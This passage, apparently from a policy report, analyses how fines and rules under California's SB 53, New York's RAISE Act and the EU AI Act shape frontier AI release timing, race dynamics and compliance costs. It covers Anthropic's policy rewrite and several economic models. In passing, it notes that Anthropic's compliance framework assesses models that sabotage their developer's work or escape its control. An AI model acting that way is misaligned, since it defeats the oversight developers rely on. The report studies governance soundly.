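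Other facts count against blaming the law for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He had been pressing for the change for about a year, since well before Newsom signed SB 53. Competition alone could explain the rewrite, and there is no direct evidence that the prospect of a fine played a part.

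Under its old policy, Anthropic could have had to buy very costly safeguards or stop work if it found that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that the company itself argued this gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed. A fine for breaking a framework could have the same effect if the duty to act depends on the developer's own finding of danger.

Anthropic had also separated its voluntary policy from its legal duties. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. Anthropic says the framework explains how it protects model weights and how it assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. The Attorney General would presumably consult this framework first. Weakening the voluntary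 policy therefore did not necessarily weaken anything that California can enforce.

Separating the voluntary policy from the compliance framework may suit a company that wants to set ambitious goals in the policy but promise in the framework only what it is sure to do. The Attorney General might argue that both documents count as frameworks under SB 53, because its definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

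Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because, as it told the legislature in a letter, developers might otherwise "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company as saying that under the law developers can't abandon their transparency commitments "quietly". That is accurate, because the law lets a developer weaken its framework, but only publicly. Anthropic publicly announced the rewrite of its own policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026).

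Some outsiders took the rewrite as a broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that a few of them now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite more favourably on balance, because they preferred an honest statement of limits to a pledge Anthropic would probably not have kept. But they worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without offering more transparency.

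### When a weak requirement lowers safety

A poorly targeted rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a model of two companies. A creator builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the creator chooses how safe to make the system, and the specialist decides how much more safety to add.

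In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. Revenue equals the final level of safety, because customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.25 costs 0.0625 and adding 0.5 costs 0.25.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and face no rule. The specialist adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25. The creator does the same, so the product ends up at 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875. The creator has no reason to cut back, because if it added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the creator's share of the revenue would fall to 0.125.

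Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the creator, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The companies were already reaching 0.5, but with this rule in place, the creator can add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work. Going from zero to 0.49 costs the specialist about 0.240, slightly less than the 0.245 it receives, so it stays in business. The creator keeps all of the 0.245 it receives, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

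That is a small drop, but with these numbers any minimum above 0.375 and below 0.5 lowers safety, so a badly chosen rule could reduce it by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't backfire, because the specialist has to meet it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some minimum will backfire whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. In their own worked example, the companies choose how to split the revenue after they learn of the rule. The creator then takes about 88% and the specialist makes no profit, but safety again ends at 0.49.

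Requirements on both companies work much better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. Each company was willing to do more if it could rely on the other, and the law makes that reliance possible.

Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect, probably because its provider pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees. If the provider cuts back, the travel agencies have to spend more to reach the required level and have less left to pay for access, so the provider loses part of what it saved. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on the split before the creator invests, and the specialist bears the whole cost of making up the difference.

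The result is a poor guide to the effects of small fines. Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that everyone complies, so "weak" regulation in their model means a low safety standard, not a small fine. The result also concerns rules for specialists, the companies that build on frontier models, whereas the European and American laws on frontier models regulate the creators. In an illustration with one creator and three specialists, a requirement on the creator alone raised safety slightly. The model is more useful as a warning to legislators against regulating only the specialists.

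### What can make a small fine larger

One release can involve several violations. A developer might skip an outside test that its framework promised, omit required testing details from its transparency report, and then state publicly that it had followed the framework. At California's maximum fine, it would take eight violations to outweigh the $7.7 million gain in the example. In New York, where repeat violations can cost more, it would take four.

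European regulators can issue an order as well as a fine, which addresses much of the objection that fines are too small. California is in a weaker position because its penalty section provides only for a fine. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction or damages.

A vague framework gives a developer only limited protection. The Attorney General could argue that a few empty sentences on the subjects SB 53 requires do not comply with the law. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. If a company claimed on its blog to have safeguards that it didn't have, the Attorney General could seek a fine even if the framework had never mentioned them.

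The September amendments exempted developers' statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The law therefore does not penalize a developer for an honest and reasonable mistake about a model's abilities. It also does not penalize silence where disclosure is not required.

The state needs evidence from inside a company to prove that it lied about its safeguards. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but amendments removed them, so an outside tester who learns that a developer has skipped a promised safeguard can't rely on this protection.

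## The case that penalties shift release dates, later or earlier

A developer that expects a fine for releasing an unready model can spend more on preparing the model, or it can change when, where or to whom it releases the model, which may be cheaper. Economists have recently published several formal analyses of these choices and disagree about which rules slow developers down.

### Five responses to a penalty

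The simplest response to the threat of a fine is to delay release until the testers have finished. The developer in the earlier example, which has $40 billion in yearly revenue and gains $7.7 million from each week's head start, would lose about $46 million by holding a model back for six weeks. It would accept that loss if the extra testing lowered its chance of a $1.2 billion fine by about four percentage points or more.

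A developer can also start with a small group of users, as Anthropic did with its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Having fewer users usually limits the harm if something goes wrong, and the early users' experience helps the developer decide whether to release the model more widely. But maximum fines don't fall with the number of users, and the American transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model. If a release to 50 partner companies counts as deployment, starting small does not postpone the report.

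A developer can avoid a law's duties by withholding a model from one jurisdiction only if the law applies to models offered there. The European rules work this way, so a developer that keeps a new model out of the EU generally avoids the duties for that model. Suppose the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, and a new model would add 10% to its revenue everywhere. If a three-month delay worldwide would cost it $1 billion, the same delay in Europe alone would cost $200 million. European customers would wait, but the developer could train its next model as fast as before.

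A cut-off date can bring a release forward. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a provider that released a general-purpose model on 1 August 2025 had two years to comply. A provider that released one on 3 August, after the cut-off, had to comply at once but could not be fined before August 2026. Releasing before the cut-off therefore gave the provider an extra year without fines, from August 2026 to August 2027.

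That year matters only if the old model still earns money by then. Frontier developers often replace their leading model within a year, and the exemption does not cover the new one, so they probably had little to gain from rushing. A company that planned to sell one model for a long time probably had more to gain. The gain also depends on how much a provider can update an exempt model before it counts as a new one. There is no direct evidence that any developer hurried a model onto the European market for this reason.

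New York's law gives developers a weaker reason to hurry. A model released in December 2026 would come out before 1 January 2027, when the state starts requiring developers to publish a transparency report. But California already requires nearly the same report, so the developer would gain little by releasing early.

The fifth response could arise if a regulator reviewed models before release and developers could not change them during the review. A developer in a race might then stop improving its model sooner to enter the review sooner, and the public would get a worse model.

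### Two developers in a race

The argument about early freezing comes from Qi (2026), *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed. In its model, two developers start work at the same time, and each chooses one release date. Waiting improves the product at a diminishing rate but delays revenue, and the first to release wins a larger market share.

In Qi's example, quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), which gives 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two. Revenue is proportional to quality. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the whole market is worth

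e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

to a company that releases at time t and has no rival. This value peaks at about 0.715 after 2.4 years, so a lone developer would release then, with a quality of 0.91.

Now suppose there are two developers and the first to release gets 60% of the market. The second then has no one to beat, so it waits the full 2.4 years and earns 40% of 0.715, or 0.286. Releasing first earns more than this after about 0.72 years, when 60% of the market's value exceeds 0.286. If either developer waited longer, the other would release first. The leader therefore releases after 0.72 years with a quality of 0.51, about 20 months earlier than it would have without a rival.

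Under the paper's own equation, the second developer waits, although Qi writes that both release at that moment. If both released after 0.72 years and split the market equally, each would earn about 0.238, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting. The example therefore predicts releases 20 months apart. The equation does not predict a cluster like the frontier releases of November 2025, which Qi cites as confirmation of simultaneous release.

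The analysis also treats quality and safety as the same thing, so that harm falls as quality rises and a perfect product does no harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not a model that can find software flaws or help design a pathogen, because such a model can do more damage as it improves. Extra months of development make it safer only if the developer spends them on safeguards.

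### What a compulsory wait would do

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse. Suppose the law requires a developer to wait three months between declaring its model finished and releasing it, with no changes allowed in between. According to Qi, developers will declare their models finished three months earlier to keep the same release date. The leader would then stop improving its model after about 0.47 years, and quality would fall from 0.51 to 0.37.

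The algebra in Qi's appendix does not support this. The wait delays both the leader's and the follower's revenue by three months, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion and does not change the date at which going first becomes worthwhile. The leader would still freeze its model after 0.72 years, at the same quality of 0.51, but would release it three months later, at 0.97 years.

Qi concedes that the harm depends on the freeze. If developers could keep improving their models during the wait, Qi expects the release to slip to 0.97 years and quality to rise to 0.62. But developers could then announce three months earlier and release on the original date, so the rule might have no effect.

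The freeze is realistic in some regulatory systems. Qi cites China, where generative AI services must pass a security assessment before deployment, but presents no evidence that this has lowered their quality. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York impose such a wait. There is far more evidence on whether reviews had such effects on drugs and medical devices.

### Standards, charges and pledges

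Qi finds that a minimum quality standard works best. Developers can't gain by releasing before they meet it, so a well-chosen standard removes the race. If society gives harm the weight Qi assumes, the best time to release is at about 2.64 years, when quality is 0.93. A stricter standard would delay a useful product too long. Qi notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may only delay release, and that Europe's technical standards have run late.

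A charge equal to the expected harm helps less. In Qi's main case, where the first-mover share is 70%, it delays release from 0.38 to 0.78 years and closes 54% of the gap in social welfare between the unregulated race and the best outcome. The charge makes a poor product expensive to release, but the first developer to release still gets most of the market.

Unlike a fine, that charge is certain. The table uses the 60% share and adds a case where developers expect to pay only one time in ten.

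| Rule | First release, in years | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Three-month wait with the model frozen, according to Qi | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| The same wait, with the algebra corrected | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Charge for expected harm, always paid | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| The same charge, paid one time in ten | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Best minimum standard, always obeyed | 2.64 | 0.93 |

A charge that developers are certain to pay delays the first release by about four months, while a one-in-ten chance of paying it delays the release by about 18 days. The standard performs so well partly because Qi assumes everyone obeys it. In practice, it would also have to be enforced with a penalty.

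Pledges to wait can also work if developers face punishment for breaking them. In Qi's analysis, developers ignore a pledge that nobody enforces, but enforceable pledges from two developers can hold both to the 2.4-year wait that a lone developer would choose. This is an argument for California's approach of fining developers that break their own safety frameworks.

The fine would have to be large to deter an early release, though. If both developers had promised to wait 2.4 years, one that released just before the other would get 60% of the market instead of 50%, which is a fifth more revenue. For a model that would have earned $10 billion, the expected fine would have to be at least $2 billion to cancel that gain, but California caps fines at $1 million per violation. Developers' frameworks also generally promise tests and safeguards rather than release dates, and developers may rewrite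 them.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Qi assumes that developers know how much harm their models will do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) drop this assumption in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their analysis, a developer is more optimistic than the regulator about a model's risks, and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

Suppose users would pay $100 million for a model. The regulator expects the model to do $150 million of harm to other people, while the developer expects $60 million of harm. If the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to make $40 million, so it releases the model. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $50 million.

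*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives the general result that the developer overvalues a release by the difference between the two estimates of harm, so charging it for actual harm does not correct its decision. A developer that expects no harm will release the model no matter how much the law charges for harm. The same reasoning applies to fines imposed only after an accident, because an optimistic developer does not expect the accident.

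In this example, a charge set in advance at the regulator's own estimate would stop the release. It works less well when the developer is deciding how widely to test the model, because the right charge then depends on what the developer privately believes. If the regulator asked about those beliefs, the developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two stages. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the number of users. After a limited release, it uses the results to decide whether to approve a wide release or order the developer to withdraw the model. The chance that a limited release reveals the risk is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number that would reveal it for certain, and α determines how likely a small release is to reveal it. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, for example, a release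 to 2,500 users has a 50% chance of revealing the risk. The regulator has to weigh the information gained from a larger limited release against the harm it might do.

This arrangement works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, and even if the developer could not pay for all the harm. A penalty could achieve the same result if it were severe enough. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax that confiscates a developer's revenue whenever it departs from the best number of users has the same effect as the approval rule, but a fine of 3% of turnover is far less severe than that.

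The Commission already has something like the second stage, because it can evaluate a model and order its withdrawal, but it has no routine power to impose the first stage. The proposal also assumes that the regulator judges the risk correctly, so an overly pessimistic regulator would block useful models. It also involves only one developer, whereas in a race, a developer limited to a few thousand users could lose its market to a rival that releases without restriction.

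### Who gets early access

The benefit of a limited release depends on what the first users do with the model. Joshua Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. If the bank gets an AI model first, it has time to repair flaws before an attack begins. The bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works during that time.

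Making the bank fully liable is not always best. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software will hurry, and the bank's additional spending may then exceed the harm it prevents. Gans finds that the best level of liability never falls as the period of exclusive access gets longer, and that full liability is best if the period is long enough. But everyone else has to wait for the model during that period, so a shorter period with partial liability can be better if wide access is valuable enough. These results apply when the bank's initial exposure to attack is small.

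The liability here falls on the bank rather than the AI developer, so the analysis does not predict how a fine on a developer would change its release date. It does suggest that a penalty pushing developers into limited releases will do more good if a breach would also harm the first users.

### Races that could end in disaster for everyone

In Qi's race, the harm falls on outsiders. Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that a catastrophe caused by one developer would ruin all of them. In Gan's model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Unlike in Qi's analysis, greater capability increases the danger, while safety research reduces it over time.

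In Gan's model, racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculates how strong competition must be for developers to race at that speed. The 69 months follow from these and other assumptions, so neither length of time is a forecast. The common rule is also extreme, because it allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

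The gap between 18 and 69 months arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but keeps the commercial advantage of finishing early. In Gan's main case, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative risk, measured as the sum of monthly risks, by about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points would be enough. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points.

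Gan applies the analysis to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Audits might make developers do more safety work, but they would still gain as much from being first. If every developer raised its share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, because safer development makes speed less risky. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but would not change the incentive to be first.

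If only one developer slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is only 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring. A penalty that holds one developer to a strict framework while its rivals promise little would probably have a similarly limited effect.

The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, Gan can't reproduce the assumed racing speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5% and 10%, though those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

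Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about developers restraining themselves. They model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

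Suppose two rival companies can each advance capability by one unit a year by racing at full speed, while safety advances by half a unit. Each unit raises a company's own profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%, so profits grow by 10% if both advance by one unit. If both race, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both keep pace with safety. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster below 5% a year, they can't keep holding back together. Above 5%, they can, because each knows that if it races, the other will too. But they may still end up racing, because racing also remains an equilibrium until the risk is high enough to rule it out.

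In Gan's model, developers choose their speed once and can't respond to one another, which may be why they race even when the danger is very high. Whether penalties are needed to slow a race therefore depends partly on whether developers can observe and respond to what their rivals do.

Restraint is harder when a company can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 20% and a 6% yearly risk from racing, restraint breaks down if companies can hide their progress for more than about eight months. At a 10% risk, restraint would hold even if they could hide it for up to four years. Requiring companies to disclose their internal capabilities could therefore slow a race, even without requiring safeguards. California's disclosure rule is poorly suited to this because developers send their summaries of internal risks to a state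 office, not to their rivals.

Fudenberg and Koh also note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they bore any of society's losses from a disaster. A fine could in principle add to the losses they bear. But a disaster that ended a company's profits would leave it little money to pay a fine, so the penalty would have to come earlier, when the company takes the risk.

### How the number of developers affects speed

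Qi finds that more competitors make developers release sooner. If the leader gets 60% of the market and the others share the rest equally, the first release comes after about 8.6 months with two developers, 3.4 months with three and 2.1 months with four. Qi concludes that a more concentrated industry would be safer, and that competition authorities might make the race worse by encouraging new entrants.

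This result depends on the leader keeping a 60% share however many rivals it has, so each new entrant makes coming second worth less. If the leader's share were instead always one and a half times each follower's, as it is with two developers, the first release would stay at 8.6 months however many developers there were.

In Gan's main case, each developer has the same computing power regardless of how many developers there are. Two developers take 27.7 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three take 18 months and face 75%, and four take 14.6 months and face 81%. If each developer is assumed to add a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

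According to Gan, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources towards speed. If these analyses are right, a penalty that drove small developers out of the market might slow the race, whatever else it did to competition.

### Which penalties slow a race and which speed it up

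A penalty slows a race if it takes away what a developer gains by being early. Gan does not model fines, but the paper's formula gives a rough idea of how large a fine would need to be. To slow three developers to the coordinated pace, a charge would have to take about 2.7% of what each stands to gain for every month it finished early. A developer that finished in 18 months instead of 69 would lose about three quarters of its gain. The European ceiling on fines, 3% of a year's turnover, is far smaller.

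A fine for missing a clear safety standard is more promising, because the developer can avoid it by doing the required safety work. It delays a release if the expected fine exceeds the profit from releasing early. The AI Act's requirement of adequate security could have this effect if the Commission makes it clear enough and enforces it. A fine for a missing transparency report will usually cause little delay, since a developer can write much of the report while it tests the model.

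Suspension orders, like those in the proposed FRONTIER Act, directly limit how fast a developer can release models. The bill's maximum fine for defying an order is $10 million a day. A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine would roughly cancel the extra revenue from a new model that raised the total by 9%. The threat of criminal prosecution for wilful defiance might well deter the developer more than the fine.

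An order against one developer can also make the race less safe if it leaves that developer behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They were playing a game rather than running companies, but in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, the company that is behind also races to catch up. Rules that bind all the leading developers at once avoid this problem.

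The clearest way for a penalty to speed up releases is to exempt models released before a set date. Legislators can weaken the incentive to release early by making the exemption short, or by ending it when a developer substantially updates the model. A fine that applies in only one region may delay releases there without slowing releases elsewhere.

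## The case that compliance costs favour large developers

Penalties may also change which companies develop frontier AI. Critics fear that small laboratories will struggle to meet the new duties, leaving the largest developers with fewer rivals.

The argument is that the fixed costs of compliance, such as lawyers, evaluators and documentation, burden small laboratories more than large ones. Some small laboratories would stop training advanced models and others would never start. Customers would go to the incumbents, which could then charge more. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, used this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024.

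Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and about 0.01% for one that earns $40 billion. If the smaller developer would otherwise keep 5% of its revenue as profit, compliance would take a fifth of that profit. Many young developers make no profit, so the money would come from their investors.

### What compliance might cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance for general-purpose models under the European Parliament's draft, the strictest then under negotiation. The non-profit, which wanted even stricter rules, assumed five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, and a second outside evaluation in case the model failed the first. It based the price of outside evaluation on interviews and on costs in industries such as cars and medical devices.

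| Cost per model, € million | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Outside evaluation | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Documents and quality management | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.41 |
| Total as a share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society calls these costs negligible. But its figures support the critics' first claim, because computing power rises a hundredfold across the table while the total compliance cost rises by only about 70%. Part of that pattern comes from its assumptions, such as that documentation costs the same for every model.

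The percentages depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included chip purchases, which brings the investment in the largest model to about €2 billion. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of a training run of that size in the high tens of millions of dollars. €1.41 million is about 1.8% of an €80 million training cost, compared with 0.07% of €2 billion. The percentage for a small laboratory that rents its chips is probably closer to 1.8%.

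The estimate also does not separately list the cost of protecting a model's weights, which may well exceed everything in the table. That cost is largely fixed too, because a thief needs only one copy, however many customers the developer has. If adequate protection cost €50 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 10% of revenue for a developer earning €500 million a year and about 0.13% for one earning €40 billion. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for the European duty to secure models than for American duties to publish documents.

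Estimates also differ over which costs to attribute to a law. In 2021 Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included a quality management system costing hundreds of thousands of euros in his estimate for the AI Act. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out because most companies that made AI systems already had one.

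Anthropic told the California legislature that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law adds little to those companies' costs, while a newcomer that would not otherwise have adopted the practices has to pay for all of them.

Estimates in hours of work are weaker evidence. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute asked chatbots to play compliance officers. Two of them projected that a Californian privacy rule on risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, against an official estimate of 120. The chatbots' figures are guesses, not measurements, and the researcher calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable".

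The anonymous, machine-written *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* estimates that compliance would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. Nobody has verified this estimate, and the analysis appears to describe the act before its amendments. But even ten times the upper figure would cost only $5.6 million at $200 an hour, or 1.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

Compliance costs may fall. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. Cheaper paperwork would help small laboratories most, because paperwork takes a larger share of their revenue, but these laboratories would still have to pay for secure buildings and outside evaluators.

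### Who is exempt

The main reply to the critics is that most small laboratories fall below the thresholds. The European Commission says only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, and training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If a company can raise €50 million to train a model, another €1 million for evaluations and documents is unlikely to stop it.

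In California, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue can limit its transparency report to basic facts and put them in the model card, a document developers commonly publish with a new model anyway. It must also report critical incidents and comply with the law's whistleblower protections. Gluck notes that New York exempts universities' academic research.

New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running its registration programme, in what the act calls pro rata shares. If the state spent $10 million a year and split the cost equally among ten companies, each would pay $1 million, which would burden the smallest company most. Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would avoid this.

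The European exemption is less secure than the American ones because it has no revenue test. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or extend the duties to one below it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a provider may contest its model's classification by arguing that it poses no systemic risk, but the provider remains bound if the Commission disagrees. A small company would need lawyers and technical evidence to make that case.

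A European provider whose models are each trained with less than 10²⁵ operations is exempt from the Act's security duties, but it still has to meet the basic duties for general-purpose models and faces the same maximum fine. That maximum is never below €15 million, so it is proportionally heaviest for the smallest companies.

| Yearly turnover | Largest European fine | Fine as a share of turnover |
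|---|---|---|
| €15 million | €15 million | 100% |
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €150 million | €15 million | 10% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers most breaches not involving general-purpose models, limits small companies' fines to the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. If those limits are €15 million and 3%, a company with a turnover of €50 million would face a fine of at most €1.5 million. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, had no such clause when the Act passed in 2024, so the same company could face a fine of up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The article requires the Commission to respect proportionality, so a fine that large is unlikely for a minor breach, but an investor deciding whether to fund a laboratory may still worry about the maximum.

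### Staying below a threshold

A revenue threshold can give a growing company a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, full compliance costs $5 million a year, and a developer keeps 20% of extra revenue as profit. The developer would need $25 million of extra revenue to pay for compliance, so only a company that expected to finish the year between $500 million and $525 million would gain by holding back sales. A company whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in less than a month.

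Thresholds based on computing power are easier to avoid. A laboratory that planned a training run 5% above the European threshold could shorten it and lose very little performance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also point out that developers can dispute which computing power counts toward the total. A developer might leave out what it used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a run that failed. If regulators respond by auditing how laboratories train their models, the audits become another compliance cost.

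The EU has some protection against developers keeping models just below the computing threshold. Steptoe notes that providers must estimate their computing power before a large training run and notify the Commission if they expect to cross the threshold, sometimes before training is complete. The AI Office can also cover models below the threshold, which makes staying just under it less valuable. But a laboratory that wants to compete with the most capable models usually can't stay below the threshold, so thresholds probably have more effect on companies that don't need a frontier model.

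### Firms that build on large models

Some of the cost may reach companies that never train a model. In *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, Fisher Phillips expects SB 53 to affect employers through the contracts under which they use or buy AI. For example, a developer that must report incidents might require its customers to report problems to it quickly.

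Laws that regulate the use of AI would burden these companies far more. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill exempted small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, but many companies far smaller than a frontier developer would still have had to comply.

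AB 1018, a Californian proposal on automated decisions, would also apply well beyond AI developers. AEI used four language models to estimate that it would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. If that is right, a company with annual revenue of $10 million would spend 2% to 6% of it on compliance each year. The frontier laws place no such direct duty on ordinary users.

### How safety demands could help newcomers

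In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) reach the opposite conclusion from the critics. They assume that the public and regulators scrutinise an incumbent more closely than a newcomer, so the incumbent has to make its model safer. If safety reduces performance, for instance because the model refuses more requests, the newcomer can match the incumbent with much less data.

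The analysis uses a simple statistical model to represent a chatbot. Each company labels some of its training examples with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest one. On a scale where a model trained only for safety has a performance error of 1, an incumbent that labels 10% of its examples for safety ends up with an error of 0.01. More data can't reduce the error further, because the safety labels still shift the model away from the most useful answers.

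A newcomer with no safety demands can label all its examples for usefulness. With N examples, its error is roughly N^(−0.34), with the exponent taken from research on language models. Ignoring constants, it needs about 760,000 examples to match an incumbent whose error is 0.01. If the incumbent has to label 20% of its examples for safety, its error rises to 0.04, and the newcomer needs only about 13,000 examples to match it.

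This can happen even when the incumbent's data is limited. In the middle range of the analysis, if the incumbent collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer has to collect only about eight times as much.

The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it also has to meet safety requirements. Halving the gap between the two companies' requirements multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight or more. If both face the same requirement and the incumbent has unlimited data, the newcomer can never catch up. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore give legislators a reason to exempt small developers, even if compliance has no fixed cost.

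However, the newcomer in this analysis succeeds by offering a less safe product, which is not the kind of competition legislators want. The advantage also disappears if safety and performance go together. Guarding a model's weights does not make its answers less useful, so a rule that mainly raises security spending would give newcomers little of this advantage.

### Who wants which rules

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53 spared small developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Covering such companies would impose fixed costs on the developers that critics of regulation want to protect. But these groups opposed the bill as written, so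 they may have raised the point mainly to argue against it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had commissioned, cautioned against generic thresholds based on developer size. Such thresholds could miss influential small developers and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. An annual compliance cost of $5 million would be less than 0.5% of that spending. They argue that a threshold this high would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. Like the spending test in the FRONTIER Act, it would also cover a well-funded laboratory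 with few customers. They concede that it could miss dangerous models behind the frontier if the necessary capabilities became cheap.

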